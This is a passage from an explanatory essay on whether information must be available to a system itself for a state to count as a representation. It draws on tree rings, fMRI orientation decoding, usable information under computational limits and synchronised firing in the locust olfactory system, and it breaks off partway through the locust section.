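# When Is Information Available to the System Itself? Internal Availability as a Criterion for Representation

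## Availability to the system itself, and why it is hard to define

Internal availability is a condition that many philosophers and scientists place on representation in minds, brains and machines. On this view, a state inside a system represents something only if the system itself, and not just an outside observer, can use the information in that state. For example, a tree in a seasonal climate adds about one ring a year, so the number of rings carries information about the tree's age, which foresters use but the tree does not. A person who remembers the way home also has a physical state that carries information, about streets and turnings, and uses that information to get there.

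The remembered route is a *representation*, meaning an internal state that stands for something and can be right or wrong about it. Its *vehicle* is the physical state that does the representing, presumably some pattern of connections between nerve cells. Its *content* is what the vehicle represents, for example that the footbridge comes after the church. If the city has moved the footbridge since the last walk, the memory is wrong, which philosophers call *misrepresentation*. Nothing in the tree corresponds to misrepresentation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Theories of Mental Content* points out that a tree may fail to grow a ring in a very bad season. A stump with eleven rings may therefore come from a tree that lived twelve years. A forester who infers an age of eleven has made a mistake, but it would be odd to say that the stump has made one.

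### Carrying information

A state carries information about something when the two are statistically dependent, so that knowing the state reduces uncertainty about the thing. The usual measure is mutual information, from the mathematical theory of communication that Claude Shannon published in 1948. Pohl, Walker and colleagues (2024), in *Clarifying the conceptual dimensions of representation in neuroscience*, build it up from entropy, which measures how uncertain the value of a variable *s* is:

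H(s) = −Σ p(sᵢ) log p(sᵢ)

The mutual information between *s* and an internal state *r* is the part of that uncertainty which knowledge of *r* removes:

I(s; r) = H(s) − H(s | r)

Suppose food is equally likely to be on the left or the right of a fork in a path, so the uncertainty about its location is 1 bit. A cell in a rat's brain is active 90 per cent of the time when the food is on the left and 10 per cent of the time when it is on the right, and is otherwise silent. Anyone who knows whether the cell is active can give one side a probability of 0.9 and the other 0.1. The remaining uncertainty is −(0.9 log₂ 0.9 + 0.1 log₂ 0.1), or about 0.47 bits, so the cell carries about 0.53 bits of information about the food's location. A cell that always matched the location would carry 1 bit, and one that fired at random would carry none.

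The measure is symmetric, so the position of the food carries just as much information about the cell as the cell carries about the food. It also does not depend on which level of activity goes with which side. If the cell were instead active on 10 per cent of the left-hand occasions and 90 per cent of the right-hand ones, the figure would still be 0.53 bits. Nor does the figure depend on what happens next in the rat. It would be the same if the cell had no connection to anything that moves the animal.

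The philosopher Fred Dretske (1983), in *Précis of Knowledge and the Flow of Information*, saw this independence from any reader as a virtue. He held that information is an objective commodity that exists whether or not anyone knows how to extract it. Many cognitive scientists of the time treated information as something that minds impose on otherwise meaningless events. Dretske objected that this assumes what a theory of mind has to explain, which is how some physical systems become able to interpret anything.

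### Why carrying information is too cheap

An effect depends on its causes, so it normally carries information about them. If carrying information were enough for representing, representations would be nearly everywhere. As Baker, Lange and colleagues (2026) point out in *Use and usability*, effects would represent their causes, causes would represent their effects, and green leaves would represent past sunlight. Each state would also represent many things at once. For example, certain cells in the primary visual cortex respond to a bright patch next to a dark one. Their activity carries information about an edge in the image, the boundary between two objects and a small element of texture, and correlation gives no reason to pick one of these as what the cells represent.

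Error is a more serious problem. On Dretske's definition, a signal carries the information that something is the case only if, given the signal and what the receiver already knows, the probability that it is the case is 1. Information therefore cannot be false. Similarly, philosophers say that smoke "naturally means" fire, in a sense that requires there to be a fire. But people believe false things, and a theory of thought has to account for that. Loosening the link between signal and fact creates another problem. Suppose that dogs usually cause a certain brain state, and that a fox in poor light sometimes causes it too. We would like to say that the state means *dog* and that the fox caused a mistake, but the correlations fit equally well with the state meaning *dog or fox*, in which case there was no mistake. Jerry Fodor named this the disjunction problem and gave it its best-known form.

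Baker and colleagues give a case in which the amount of information stays fixed while the errors come and go. A person puts on prism glasses that flip the image and reaches to the left for an object on the right. The person's visual system still depends statistically on the scene as strongly as that of someone without the glasses. The case is like that of the rat's backwards cell, except that here the error appears in an arm movement.

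It would go too far to say that no theory built on probabilities can make room for error. Sebastián and Artiga, in *Can Informational Theories account for Metarepresentation?*, discuss a proposal by Marius Usher that compares probabilities instead of demanding certainty. In their reconstruction a state Rᵢ represents Sᵢ if and only if, for every alternative j,

P(Rᵢ | Sᵢ) > P(Rᵢ | Sⱼ) and P(Sᵢ | Rᵢ) > P(Sᵢ | Rⱼ)

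Sᵢ makes Rᵢ more likely than any other candidate does, and Rᵢ makes Sᵢ more likely than any other internal state does. If a fox triggers the dog state, this definition counts the state as wrong. Sebastián and Artiga accept this but object that the two inequalities cannot distinguish a state that represents another mental state from one that represents the outside world and is merely regularly caused by that mental state. Isaac (2018) is even more optimistic about the informational approach and argues that Shannon's mathematics already implicitly contains an adequate theory of content.

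Better inequalities, however, don't help distinguish the tree from the walker. A tree is more likely to have twelve rings at age twelve than at any other age, and it is more likely to be twelve years old if it has twelve rings than if it has any other number. The stump therefore meets both of Usher's conditions, and the formula even classes the missing ring as an error. The conditions are meant for states that are already candidates for mental representation, so something else has to explain what makes a state a candidate.

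### The criterion

The most common suggestion is that it comes from the rest of the system. In general form:

> A state R in a system S represents X only if the information that R carries about X is available to S.

This is a necessary condition, and most of its defenders add others. Neuroscientists have a practical reason to adopt it. Pohl and colleagues imagine a volunteer who looks at apples and decides whether to eat them. One neural response tracks ripeness and leads to the decision. Activity from it spills over into a second area that plays no part in the decision. The spillover carries information about ripeness, and even about the coming decision, because the spillover and the decision share causes. But a researcher who calls the spillover the volunteer's representation of ripeness has misdescribed how the volunteer decides. Pohl and colleagues therefore expect the brain to use the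 information in a representation. *Interpreting Encoding and Decoding Models* (2018) similarly argues that interpreting information in brain recordings as a representation adds the claim that the activity serves to convey that information to other parts of the brain.

Philosophers arrive at the criterion by asking how a system could detect its own errors. *What does it mean to represent?* (2022) reports Mark Bickhard's argument against theories that define a state's content by its history. He argues that this history lies outside the system, so only an external observer can grasp it, and the system cannot check whether it has applied the representation correctly. Bickhard wants the system's own workings to define content. *A Tale of Two Animats* (2017), on what it takes for a system to have goals, contains a related objection to correlation measures, which is that an independent observer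 has to select and categorise the relevant features of the environment before anyone can compute them.

Availability has to be a weaker condition than use but a stronger one than mere presence, and Baker and colleagues accordingly distinguish information, usability and use. Someone who remembers a route and never walks it again still remembers it. Baker and colleagues mention a person who has memorised a foreign phrase by sound alone. The stored pattern hardly affects how that person responds to the language until some lessons later. A criterion that required present use would exclude both cases.

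Not everyone accepts the criterion. In *Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence?*, Campero, Shiller and colleagues (2025) consider it far from established what counts as a representation, and they cite the philosopher Rosa Cao's view that a representation needs a downstream user as one position among several. *Readout Representation* (2025) uses a purely informational definition, in which a pattern of neural features represents a signal on the basis of the information it conveys, which a readout procedure extracts. The definition of that procedure includes no user inside the system. This may be enough for a researcher who wants to know what a neural signal contains, but it does not distinguish information the system itself can use from information that only an outside observer can extract.

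### Trivial or circular

Everything now depends on the word "available", and there is a short argument that no definition of it can succeed.

1. A state represents X only if the information it carries about X is available to the system.
2. A definition of "available" uses either purely causal terms or terms such as "read", "interpret" and "use as information about X".
3. In purely causal terms, information is available when the state that carries it has effects in the system.
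4. Nearly every state of a physical system has effects in that system. On the causal reading the criterion excludes almost nothing.
5. To read a state, to interpret it or to use it as information about X is already to represent something. On the other reading the criterion presupposes representation.
6. So the criterion is either trivial or circular.

The tree example shows why step 4 matters. Rings thicken the trunk, and a thicker trunk bends less in the wind, so the way the tree sways carries information about its age. Pohl and colleagues recommend a more careful causal test, intervention, in which researchers change the neural response directly and see whether this alters the information that later processes receive. The test works well for brains, and it rules out the spillover area, since a change there doesn't affect the volunteer's decision. But the tree also passes, because stripping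 the outer rings from a trunk makes it bend more. When neuroscientists apply the test to a brain, they already assume that the later processes are of the right kind, such as perceiving or deciding. A definition of availability would have to state that assumption explicitly.

As for step 5, the definition "Information is available to a system when the system can read it" may well be true despite being circular, but it doesn't help anyone work out which physical systems read. Causal theories of content are held to the same standard, since they are meant to explain meaning without relying on other notions that already involve meaning. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, there is no general agreement that any approach meets this standard, and the recurring problem is the risk that semantic elements will slip back in.

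The argument is weakest at steps 2 and 3. There may be conditions that are stronger than "has some effect" but do not presuppose "interprets as being about X". For example, the effect might have to vary with X in a particular way, or natural selection might have to have preserved the state because of the effect. Step 3 ignores these possibilities because it treats the weakest causal definition as the only one. Anyone who uses the criterion therefore has to supply such a condition, but the argument does not refute the criterion.

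### Readers inside readers

The circular reading leads to a well-known infinite regress. Suppose that a brain state represents a street only because something in the brain reads it. The reader must then take the state to be about a street, so the reader has a representation of its own. By the same rule, that second representation needs a reader too, and so on. Philosophers call the inner reader a homunculus, a "little man" in the head who looks at the pictures there.

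The standard reply allows the little men, provided they are stupid. Sober (1982), in *Why Must Homunculi Be So Stupid?*, attributes it to Fred Attneave, Jerry Fodor and Daniel Dennett. Its best-known statement is in Dennett's *Brainstorms* (1978), quoted at length in his *Competition in the brain* (2008). A programmer divides an intelligent task into smaller tasks for subsystems, and keeps dividing until the workers at the bottom only add, subtract or pick the larger of two numbers, so a machine can replace them. William Lycan, who also defends the strategy, describes the team members as "individually more specialized and less talented" than the whole. Figdor, in *The Fallacy of the Homuncular Fallacy*, identifies three requirements: the capacities of the parts must differ from the capacity being explained, they must be simpler than it, and the division must continue until no intelligence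 remains in the parts.

Applied to the walker, it might start with a navigator who knows the way home. The navigator could be replaced by an ordered store of landmarks, a comparer that checks the present view against the next landmark, and a trigger that starts a turn when the two match. The comparer has no concept of home or streets. It could be divided further, into units that each become active when two inputs arrive together. Such a unit understands nothing, and no one would look for a reader inside it.

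This does stop the regress, or at least shows that it need not start. Lance Nizami disagrees in *Reductionism ad absurdum*, arguing that neither Attneave nor Dennett gets rid of the homunculus. Dennett still considers the strategy basically right, but he now thinks he stopped the analysis a step too early, because neurons, unlike a computer's adders, compete with one another for energy and influence. Figdor questions the ban on clever parts. She uses an example from Sober: planets rotate and so do the nuclei of their atoms, and nobody thinks that using the same word at both levels makes the explanation empty. Physics has equations that determine what counts as rotating, whatever the object. If psychology has equally good standards for deciding or remembering, she argues, then parts may decide and remember as well.

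Her point bears directly on availability. A reader made of smaller readers would be harmless if we had an independent standard for what counts as reading. Nobody has yet supplied such a standard for availability, and Dennett's strategy does not supply one either. The bottom of the hierarchy contains only cause and effect, which a tree also contains. Somewhere between the coincidence-detecting units and the walker, it becomes true that the system has taken up information about streets. Dividing the system into smaller parts does not show where this happens, or why nothing similar happens between the units of a tree trunk.

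### Defining the terms together

Another reply is that it is not a fault for terms to be interdependent. In "How to Define Theoretical Terms" (1970), the philosopher David Lewis described a way to define a whole group of new terms at once. One writes down the theory in which they occur, using only familiar vocabulary for everything else, and replaces each new term with a variable. The result has the form "there are things x, y and z that are related to one another, and to these familiar things, in such and such ways". The new terms refer to whatever things fit that description. In a 1972 paper, Lewis compared this to a detective who tells a group of listeners that X, Y and Z conspired to commit a murder, then describes what each of them did. The names are new to the listeners, but if exactly three people fit the story, the listeners learn from it who X, Y and Z are, even though the detective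 describes each of them partly through the others.

"Representation", "reader" and "available" could be defined together in a causal theory. In a toy theory of this kind, conditions of kind *x* bring about a state *y*, *y* alters a part *z*, and *z* alters what the whole system does. Here *y* is the representation, *x* is what it represents, and *z* is the reader. The terms depend on one another, but there is no vicious circle because the description as a whole contains only causal vocabulary.

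Lewis's method cannot determine which theory, and so which causal role, is the right one. The toy version is far too permissive, because a tree satisfies it. The growing season produces a ring, the ring stiffens the trunk, and the stiffness changes how the tree sways. Excluding the tree requires a further condition, perhaps that the movement *succeeds* when *x* obtains, or that *z* responds to *y* *as a sign* of *x*. But "as a sign of" is a representational term, so including it among the familiar terms makes the definition circular again. "Succeeds" may or may not do the same, depending on how one explains success. The method therefore answers only the complaint that definitions of availability are circular merely because their terms are defined together.

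### Four questions for any definition

A definition of availability therefore has to answer four questions.

1. **Which part or whole is the system?** Baker and colleagues count as the user of a representation whatever process the state feeds into and that performs the task in question. That may be a whole mouse finding its way, or a single brain area that passes its results to the next. On their account it may also be a scientist outside the animal. Information can be available to an area and not to the animal, and if an outside scientist will do as the user, "the system itself" no longer restricts anything.

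2. **What counts as taking up the information?** An encrypted file, in another of their examples, represents its original contents only for those who have the key and the means to decrypt it. A computer without the key can still copy the file or delete it, and both are effects of a sort. A definition has to say which effects count, and whether they must occur or need only be possible.

3. **Can the definition state both without representational terms?** "Read", "interpret" and "treat as" fail at once. "Task", "goal", "signal" and "error" need an explanation first, because each has a harmless causal sense and another that assumes a mind.

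4. **Does the result admit too much or too little?** It should exclude the rings of the tree, however much they affect the way it bends. It should include the walker's memory of the route, also on days when the walker stays at home.

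## Orientation decoded from a brain scan: what an observer can read

By one definition, the information a state carries about something is available if a reader of limited power could extract it. The limit is necessary because a reader with unlimited power could extract everything the state carries, so "available" would mean only that the state carries the information. This definition is attractive because we can define "limited power" exactly in mathematics, as a set of permitted calculations, without mentioning interpretation or understanding.

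Neuroscientists rely on a version of this definition whenever they train a simple computer program to infer from a recording of someone's brain what that person was looking at. They call this *decoding*.

### Decoding a grating

*Decoding the visual and subjective contents of the human brain* (Kamitani and Tong, 2005), an influential early study, used functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which tracks changes in blood oxygen as an indirect sign of neural activity. Four people lay in the scanner and looked at striped patterns called gratings. Each grating had one of eight orientations, 22.5 degrees apart, and flashed on and off for 16 seconds. The stripes shifted at random from flash to flash, so the brightness of any one point on the screen did not indicate the orientation. Each person saw each orientation 20 to 24 times.

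The scanner measures activity in small cubes of tissue called voxels, here 3 mm along each side. In the primary visual cortex (V1), cells that prefer the same orientation lie together in columns, which in monkeys are at most half a millimetre wide. A voxel therefore covers many columns with different preferences, and single voxels hardly distinguished one orientation from another. Kamitani and Tong expected each voxel to have a slight bias all the same, and combined hundreds of them. For each orientation θ their decoder computed a weighted sum of the voxel responses x₁ to x_d:

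g_θ(x) = w₀ + w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w_d x_d

A learning algorithm set the weights using trials labeled with the correct orientation, so that each orientation's sum was largest when that orientation was shown. On a new trial, the decoder output the orientation with the largest sum. Kamitani and Tong always tested the decoder on trials they had not used for training.

With 400 voxels from V1 and its neighbour V2, the typical (root mean square) error was 17.9, 21.0, 22.2 and 31.2 degrees for the four people. Guessing would give about 53 degrees. For two of them, a decoder trained on one day did almost as well on scans from more than a month later. To rule out eye movements as the source, the experimenters also showed independent gratings to the left and right of the point of gaze. Each half of the brain receives signals from the opposite side of the visual field, and its activity predicted the grating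 on that side 96.1 per cent of the time. It predicted the grating on its own side 54.9 per cent of the time, close to the 50 per cent expected by chance.

The last part of the experiment used two gratings laid over each other, at 45 and 135 degrees. Participants had to watch for small changes in the width of the stripes in one of them. A decoder trained on single gratings then identified the attended grating nearly 80 per cent of the time. The image was the same whichever grating the person attended to, so the activity reflected something about the person's state of mind as well as the image. The experiment directly established that a computer outside the head, trained with the right answers, can predict the orientation from a weighted sum of voxels. It did not directly establish that the decoder had found the brain's own representation of orientation.

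### Why the reader has to be simple

Kamitani and Tong deliberately used a linear decoder, which computes only weighted sums. A more flexible decoder could have worked out the orientation from the brightness of individual points in the image, without orientation-selective cells, so its success would not have been evidence about the brain. They checked that their linear decoder could not do this. It performed poorly on the raw pixels of small gratings but succeeded when they first passed the images through orientation filters and then a threshold, which is roughly what cells in V1 do.

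Anyone can see the orientation in the picture, so the pixels contain it. But because the stripes shift at random, the information is in which pixels match each other, not in the brightness of any one pixel, and a weighted sum cannot express matching. The smallest example has two independent bits, x₁ and x₂, each equally likely to be 0 or 1. The target Y is their "exclusive or" (XOR), which is 1 if the bits differ and 0 if they match. Y has 1 bit of uncertainty before the bits are known and none afterwards, so the pair carries 1 bit of information about Y.

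How much of that bit can a linear reader extract? Xu and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, defined a quantity that answers such questions. Let V be the set of prediction rules that the reader is able to apply. A rule f takes X as input and gives a probability to each possible value of Y. Its penalty is −log₂ of the probability it gave to the value that turned out to be correct, so a confident right answer costs nothing and a fifty-fifty guess costs 1 bit. The uncertainty that remains for this reader is the lowest average penalty that any rule in V can reach or approach:

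H_V(Y | X) = inf_{f ∈ V} E[−log₂ f[X](Y)]

Usable information is the difference that the input makes, where ∅ stands for no input:

I_V(X → Y) = H_V(Y | ∅) − H_V(Y | X)

If V contains every possible rule, this quantity equals Shannon's mutual information. A smaller set gives the same amount or less, as long as restricting the rules doesn't make Y harder to predict without any input.

Let V be logistic regression, a standard linear method. It computes a score z = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + b and gives Y = 1 the probability 1/(1 + e^(−z)). The four cases are equally likely:

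| x₁ | x₂ | Y | Score z | x₁ + x₂ − 2x₁x₂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | b | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | b + w₂ | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | b + w₁ | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | b + w₁ + w₂ | 0 |

A good rule needs high scores where Y is 1 and low scores where Y is 0. But the two scores for Y = 1 and the two scores for Y = 0 have the same sum, 2b + w₁ + w₂, so any weights that raise the first total raise the second equally. The penalty is log₂(1 + e^z) when Y is 0 and log₂(1 + e^(−z)) when Y is 1. Over the four cases the exponents sum to zero, and because the curve log₂(1 + e^t) bends upwards, the average penalty can't fall below the curve's value at zero, which is 1 bit. The best rule therefore sets b, w₁ and w₂ to zero and gives Y = 1 a probability of 1/2 in every case, so logistic regression on the two bits extracts 0 bits of information about Y.

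If the product x₁x₂ is added as a third input, a linear reader can compute x₁ + x₂ − 2x₁x₂, which equals Y in every case, as the last column shows. With the score z = 10(x₁ + x₂ − 2x₁x₂ − ½), the correct answer gets a probability of about 0.993, and the remaining uncertainty is about 0.01 bits. Factors larger than 10 bring that uncertainty arbitrarily close to zero, so the usable information is the full bit. The product is a function of the two bits, so it adds no Shannon information about Y. It only puts the existing information into a form that a linear reader can use.

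The figure of 0 also depends on the scoring method. The linear rule "answer 1 unless both bits are 0" is right in three of the four cases, so an experimenter who counted correct answers would report that a linear reader does better than chance.

### Information, usefulness, format and use

Baker and colleagues argue that processing can increase usable information, even though it can only preserve or destroy Shannon information. This could explain why the brain passes visual signals through so many stages. The retina's output, for instance, carries information about which object is in view, but a linear decoder can recover the object only after later stages of the visual system have reworked the signal.

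They treat format as one of four aspects of a state: whether it carries information, whether the information is *useful* (relevant to the system's goals), whether it is in a *usable format*, and whether the system *actually uses* it, so that the state makes a causal difference downstream. A state can have some of these without the others. The retina carries useful information about an object's identity, but in an unusable format. A rat searching a maze for food may have brain activity from which anyone could easily decode the texture of the walls, although texture has no bearing on the route. If the rat starts looking for a wall to climb, the same information becomes useful without any change in its format.

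Baker and colleagues use these aspects to define three levels of talk about representation. At Level 1, any state that carries information about something represents it. Level 2 requires that the information be useful, in a usable format, or both. Level 3 requires that it actually be used. Suppose someone has to judge which way a cloud of moving dots is drifting overall. Many parts of the nervous system carry information about the direction of some of the dots, and at Level 2 all of these are representations. At Level 3, only the ones that contribute to the judgement are. Baker and colleagues do not rank the levels, which they think serve different kinds of research. But in an informal poll at a 2024 conference, they asked researchers which level they think at and which level they publish at. Some said they think at Level 3 and publish at Level 2, and nobody reported the opposite.

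Decoding studies such as Kamitani and Tong's belong at Level 2, which has one clear advantage over bare information: it allows for error. People sometimes see a face in an electrical outlet. Suppose that the fusiform face area, a region that responds strongly to faces, carries enough information to distinguish faces from outlets, but only in a complicated format. A linear decoder will then classify some outlets as faces, and Baker and colleagues suggest that we may call these cases misrepresentations. But a more powerful decoder would classify the same brain activity correctly, so whether the brain has misrepresented the outlet depends on which decoder we take to be the relevant one.

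Baker and colleagues also discuss what they call availability, which depends on where a state sits in the system. If activity in area A cannot influence area B, or influences it too slowly or with too much loss, then B cannot use the information, however simple its format. They admit that this already leans towards Level 3. It also exposes a gap in the definition by limited readers, because an area with no outgoing connections could hold a perfectly linear code, and a decoder would find the code there as easily as anywhere else.

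### The experimenter and the cortex

In *Is neuroimaging measuring information in the brain?*, de-Wit, Alexander and colleagues (2016) make the most direct attack on decoding as evidence of availability. They argue that most studies treat the experimenter as the receiver of the signal, when neuroscience should ask what the rest of the cortex can receive. They illustrate this with two thermostat designs. In one, the heater runs for as long as current flows in the wire. In the other, each pulse of current toggles the heater between on and off. A technician who measures only the current cannot tell what it will do to the heater. De-Wit and colleagues conclude, contrary to Dretske, that no information is objective. The example does not support so strong a conclusion, since the current depends statistically on the temperature in either design. But it does show that measuring the current is not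 enough to determine which of its features matter to the heater.

A cell in V2 receives input from a small region of V1, whereas a decoder usually draws on voxels from all over V1. Probably no cell in V2 could compute the decoder's sum, although de-Wit and colleagues allow that cells in later areas, which cover more of the visual field, might. They also mention DF, a patient with brain damage. Researchers can reconstruct an orderly map of the visual field from scans of her V1, and an outsider could use it to tell where objects lie relative to each other. DF herself is severely impaired at judging this. Her case shows that an orderly map can exist in a brain whose owner cannot report what an observer could read from it. It does not show that healthy people make no use of the map, because DF's brain damage may have cut off the areas that would normally receive its signals.

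In *Decoding the Brain*, Ritchie, Kaplan and Klein (2017) argue against what they call the decoder's dictum, the claim that if we can decode information from neural activity, that is strong evidence that the activity represents it. The best argument for the dictum is that a linear decoder adds up weighted inputs much as a neuron does, so the next neuron should be able to extract whatever the decoder can. Ritchie and colleagues accept the similarity but deny that it supports the dictum because, they say, linear decoders are "informationally greedy": they exploit any difference between two conditions, whether or not the brain exploits it too.

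Orientation in V1 is their main example. Nobody doubts that V1 has cells for orientation, but researchers dispute why the decoder works. Kamitani and Tong favoured the uneven sampling of columns by voxels. Others point to the edges of the stimulus, or to a coarser pattern across the whole of V1, a preference for lines that radiate from the centre of gaze. When Kamitani and Tong evened out the radial pattern in their data, the average error rose only from 22.7 to 26.7 degrees. Alink, Walther and colleagues (2017), in *Local opposite orientation preferences in V1*, found voxels with opposite preferences side by side in one small patch and could decode orientation from either set, so the coarse pattern cannot be the full explanation. But even if the columns turn out to be the source, the decoder still depends on how they happen to fall into the scanner's 3 mm cubes, and no cell in V2 receives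 its input grouped that way.

Decoding can point to the wrong area. Most cells in the motion area V5, also called MT+, respond to the direction of movement, compared with fewer than half of those in V1. Yet in one study that Ritchie and colleagues cite, a decoder identified motion with 86 per cent accuracy from V1 and only 65 per cent from V5. A decoder can also miss information that an area carries. In some face-selective areas of the macaque brain, single cells clearly distinguish one face from another, but a decoder using fMRI data cannot, probably because cells with different preferences are too evenly mixed.

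### Whether behaviour follows the patterns

If the brain reads a pattern, the quality of the pattern should affect what the person does. Williams, Dang and Kanwisher (2007), in *Only some spatial patterns of fMRI response are read out*, compared trials on which people judged a shape's category correctly with trials on which they judged it incorrectly. They found category information in both the early visual areas, which contain maps of the visual field, and the lateral occipital cortex, a later area involved in recognising shapes. The pattern was stronger on correct trials only in the later area. They concluded that the brain reads out some patterns during the task and not others.

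The result fits the criticism because performance does not seem to depend on this decodable information. The early areas may still contribute to the task, since signals about the shape reach the later area largely through them. They may hold good information on every trial, with some of it corrupted at later stages. De-Wit and colleagues welcome the method but also ask which part of the brain could collect signals from the whole of the later area, as the decoder does.

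Grootswagers, Cichy and Carlson (2018), in *Finding decodable information that can be read out in behaviour*, tested whether decodable brain activity predicts how quickly people classify individual images. A linear decoder that separates animate from inanimate objects draws a boundary through the space of possible activity patterns. If the brain uses a similar boundary to decide, images whose patterns lie far from it should be easier and quicker to classify. The researchers took two existing sets of scans, each from 15 people, who had seen 92 images in one set and 118 in the other while doing an unrelated task. They trained decoders on small clusters of voxels throughout the scanned regions and measured how far each image's pattern fell from the boundary. Separate groups of 50 people sorted the same images online as fast as they could.

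In the first set of scans, 11,745 voxels held decodable information about whether an object was animate, and distance from the boundary predicted reaction times to animate objects in 6,410. In the second set, the figures were 8,824 and 2,015. The gap was much larger for some other distinctions. For example, 10,661 voxels distinguished faces from bodies, but only 226 predicted how fast people recognised the faces, and none predicted how fast they recognised the bodies. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), a paper on explaining artificial neural networks, cites the study as evidence that researchers should distinguish decodable information from the information that later processing uses.

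The successful voxels are harder to interpret. The people in the scanner were not sorting anything, and the reaction times came from other people, so the study concerns a format that the brain could read but doesn't show the brain reading it. Grootswagers and colleagues say they claim no causal link with behaviour. It is also odd that no voxel in either set predicted reaction times for inanimate objects. If the brain decided by distance from the boundary, we might expect distance to matter on both sides. Ritchie and colleagues object more generally that an area can predict behaviour even if the brain doesn't use its information, as with the spillover in the example of the apples.

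Defenders of decoding can reply that the brain probably uses information that is in a simple format. Baker and colleagues call this assumption reasonable, though not always justified. Simple formats are usually hard to produce. The retina's signal has to pass through several stages before a linear decoder can recover the object, and it would be strange for a brain to do that work without using the result. Kriegeskorte and Diedrichsen (2019) also interpret neural activity patterns as having the function of conveying information about the world. The reply is strong where the brain has clearly had to build the format, as with objects. It is much weaker for voxel patterns in V1, whose simple format may result partly from the layout of columns or blood vessels.

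Information can also end up in a simple format as a by-product. Suppose a system has a unit that is active only when two inputs are both 1, because the system needs to detect that coincidence. The unit's output is the product x₁x₂, so a linear decoder can recover the XOR of the inputs from the inputs and this product, even if no part of the system needs the XOR. Baker and colleagues describe a similar finding in an artificial network trained only to sort images into categories that do not depend on the object's pose. A linear decoder can recover the pose from the network's middle layers, but not from its input. The middle layers may use pose to compute the category, but successful decoding alone does not show whether they do.

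### Which reader?

All of this suggests that "a reader of limited power" is too vague, and that the limits should be those of the system in question. Neuroscientists use linear decoders partly because complex ones need more data, and partly as a stand-in for the next stage of processing in the brain. Baker and colleagues point out that a linear decoder may be less powerful than that stage in one way, because single neurons can perform nonlinear computations, and more powerful in another, because a neuron is connected to only a few of the cells that the decoder combines.

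They use the retina as an example. A sufficiently specialised nonlinear decoder could recover objects from the retina's output, and an ordinary person's brain contains one. So one might say that the retina represents objects for its owner, but not for an eavesdropper with less computing power. They compare this with an encrypted file, which can be read only with both a key and the means to decrypt it. XOR encryption shows why both are needed. In the simplest secure scheme, the sender uses XOR to combine each bit of the message with a random bit of the key. Someone who intercepts only the encrypted bits has no information about the message. Someone who also has the key has all the information in Shannon's sense, but can use none of it if they can only compute weighted sums.

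The definition becomes circular when we try to specify the set V. Whether information is available to a system depends on V, and the right V is the set of readers that the system has. To specify that set, we have to know which of the system's parts can read the state and what they can read from it, which is what we wanted the definition to tell us. Baker and colleagues make the same point about method, that choosing a decoder to test what is usable already assumes something about what the system can decode. The formula for usable information gives a definite answer for any V, but it doesn't determine which V to use.

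We must also decide whether to count only the readers a system has now or also those it could acquire. The formula takes the best rule in V, and Kamitani and Tong's algorithm found good weights because it had the correct orientations to learn from. A brain at any moment has one particular set of connections. A person who reaches the wrong way through prism glasses has good information about where the object is, in a format that slightly different connections could use. Baker and colleagues describe such cases as misuse of the information. The object's true position is unavailable to this person if availability means what the present connections extract. If it also includes what the person could learn to extract, we need to know what the system is able to learn to read, so the account is still circular.

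The set of readers V can be specified in purely causal terms, but this doesn't rule out the tree. An anatomist can trace which cells in V1 connect to a cell in V2, and a physiologist can measure how that cell combines their signals, without either having to decide whether the cell "reads" anything. However, the number of rings gives the tree's age in about the simplest possible format, so even the weakest linear reader can extract it. The trunk, whose bending depends on the sum of the rings' widths, would also be on a physical list of readers unless some further condition excluded it.

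For a brain, the physical description is still useful because it replaces a guess about what the next stage can extract with facts about that stage. Those facts have to come from recordings of the cells that receive V1's signals, or from experiments that alter the signals on their way to those cells, because a scan of V1 cannot supply them.

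## Synchronised firing in insect smell: what the next neurons respond to

Information in a state might be available to a system if the state makes a causal difference *downstream*, meaning in the parts of the system that receive its signals. This definition depends on whether the next stage would behave differently if the state were different, not on what some possible reader could extract. Researchers can test this by intervention, as Pohl and colleagues recommend.

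In *Mechanisms and Function of Neural Synchronization in an Insect Olfactory System*, MacLeod (1999) includes a requirement similar to internal availability in the definition of a neural code. The information in the code must be available to the animal itself, not only to a physiologist, and altering the code at one stage should alter how the next stage represents the stimulus.

### How odours synchronise neurons

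According to *Network architecture underlying maximal separation of neuronal representations*, about 90,000 receptor neurons send smell signals from a locust's antenna to the antennal lobe, the first relay in the brain. The lobe contains about 800 projection neurons, which carry its output, and about 300 inhibitory neurons that act only within it. The projection neurons connect to about 50,000 small neurons called Kenyon cells in the mushroom body, a structure involved in learning and memory.

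When a puff of odour reaches the antenna, an electrode in the mushroom body records a voltage that rises and falls 20 to 30 times a second until the odour stops. Clean air doesn't produce this rhythm. The rhythm arises because many projection neurons fire in the same part of each cycle. Each neuron fires in time with the others only during certain stretches of the response, and the odour determines which stretches. Laurent, Wehr and Davidowitz (1996), in *Temporal Representations of Odors in an Olfactory Network*, found that a neuron's response pattern differs from odour to odour but stays stable when the same odour returns. The group of neurons firing together therefore changes from cycle to cycle, in a sequence characteristic of the odour.

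The information about which odour is present lies in which neurons fire together, and when. The rhythm as a whole contains little of it, since every odour produces the same range of frequencies. Suppose neurons A and B each fire on 10 of the 20 cycles in a second. With one odour they fire on the same 10 cycles, and with another odour B fires on the 10 that A misses. Comparing the times of the spikes (the brief electrical pulses that neurons send) distinguishes the odours, but counting spikes doesn't, because each neuron produces 10 in both cases.

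An experimenter who records from both neurons can make this comparison, but it is less obvious that the locust can. The experimenter can also time each spike from the start of the puff, using a clock that the insect doesn't have. In *Reading spike timing without a clock*, Panzeri, Ince and colleagues (2014) say it is unclear whether and how later networks can access information in precise spike timing. They review ways to test whether neural activity itself provides the time reference. In the locust, the shared rhythm might provide it.

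### Taking the synchrony away

Testing whether the timing matters requires changing it without changing how much each neuron fires. MacLeod found that picrotoxin comes close to doing this. The drug blocks the fast inhibition that normally keeps the projection neurons synchronised. Injecting it into the antennal lobe abolished the rhythm, but each projection neuron kept its slower, odour-specific pattern of firing and pausing.

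MacLeod, Bäcker and Laurent (1998), in *Who reads temporal information contained across synchronized and oscillatory spike trains?*, used the drug to look for neurons that respond to the synchrony. Kenyon cells receive the projection neurons' signals directly, but each one rarely fires, which makes them hard to study. The researchers therefore chose neurons two connections downstream from the projection neurons, in the β-lobe of the mushroom body. Each of these neurons collects signals from thousands of Kenyon cells.

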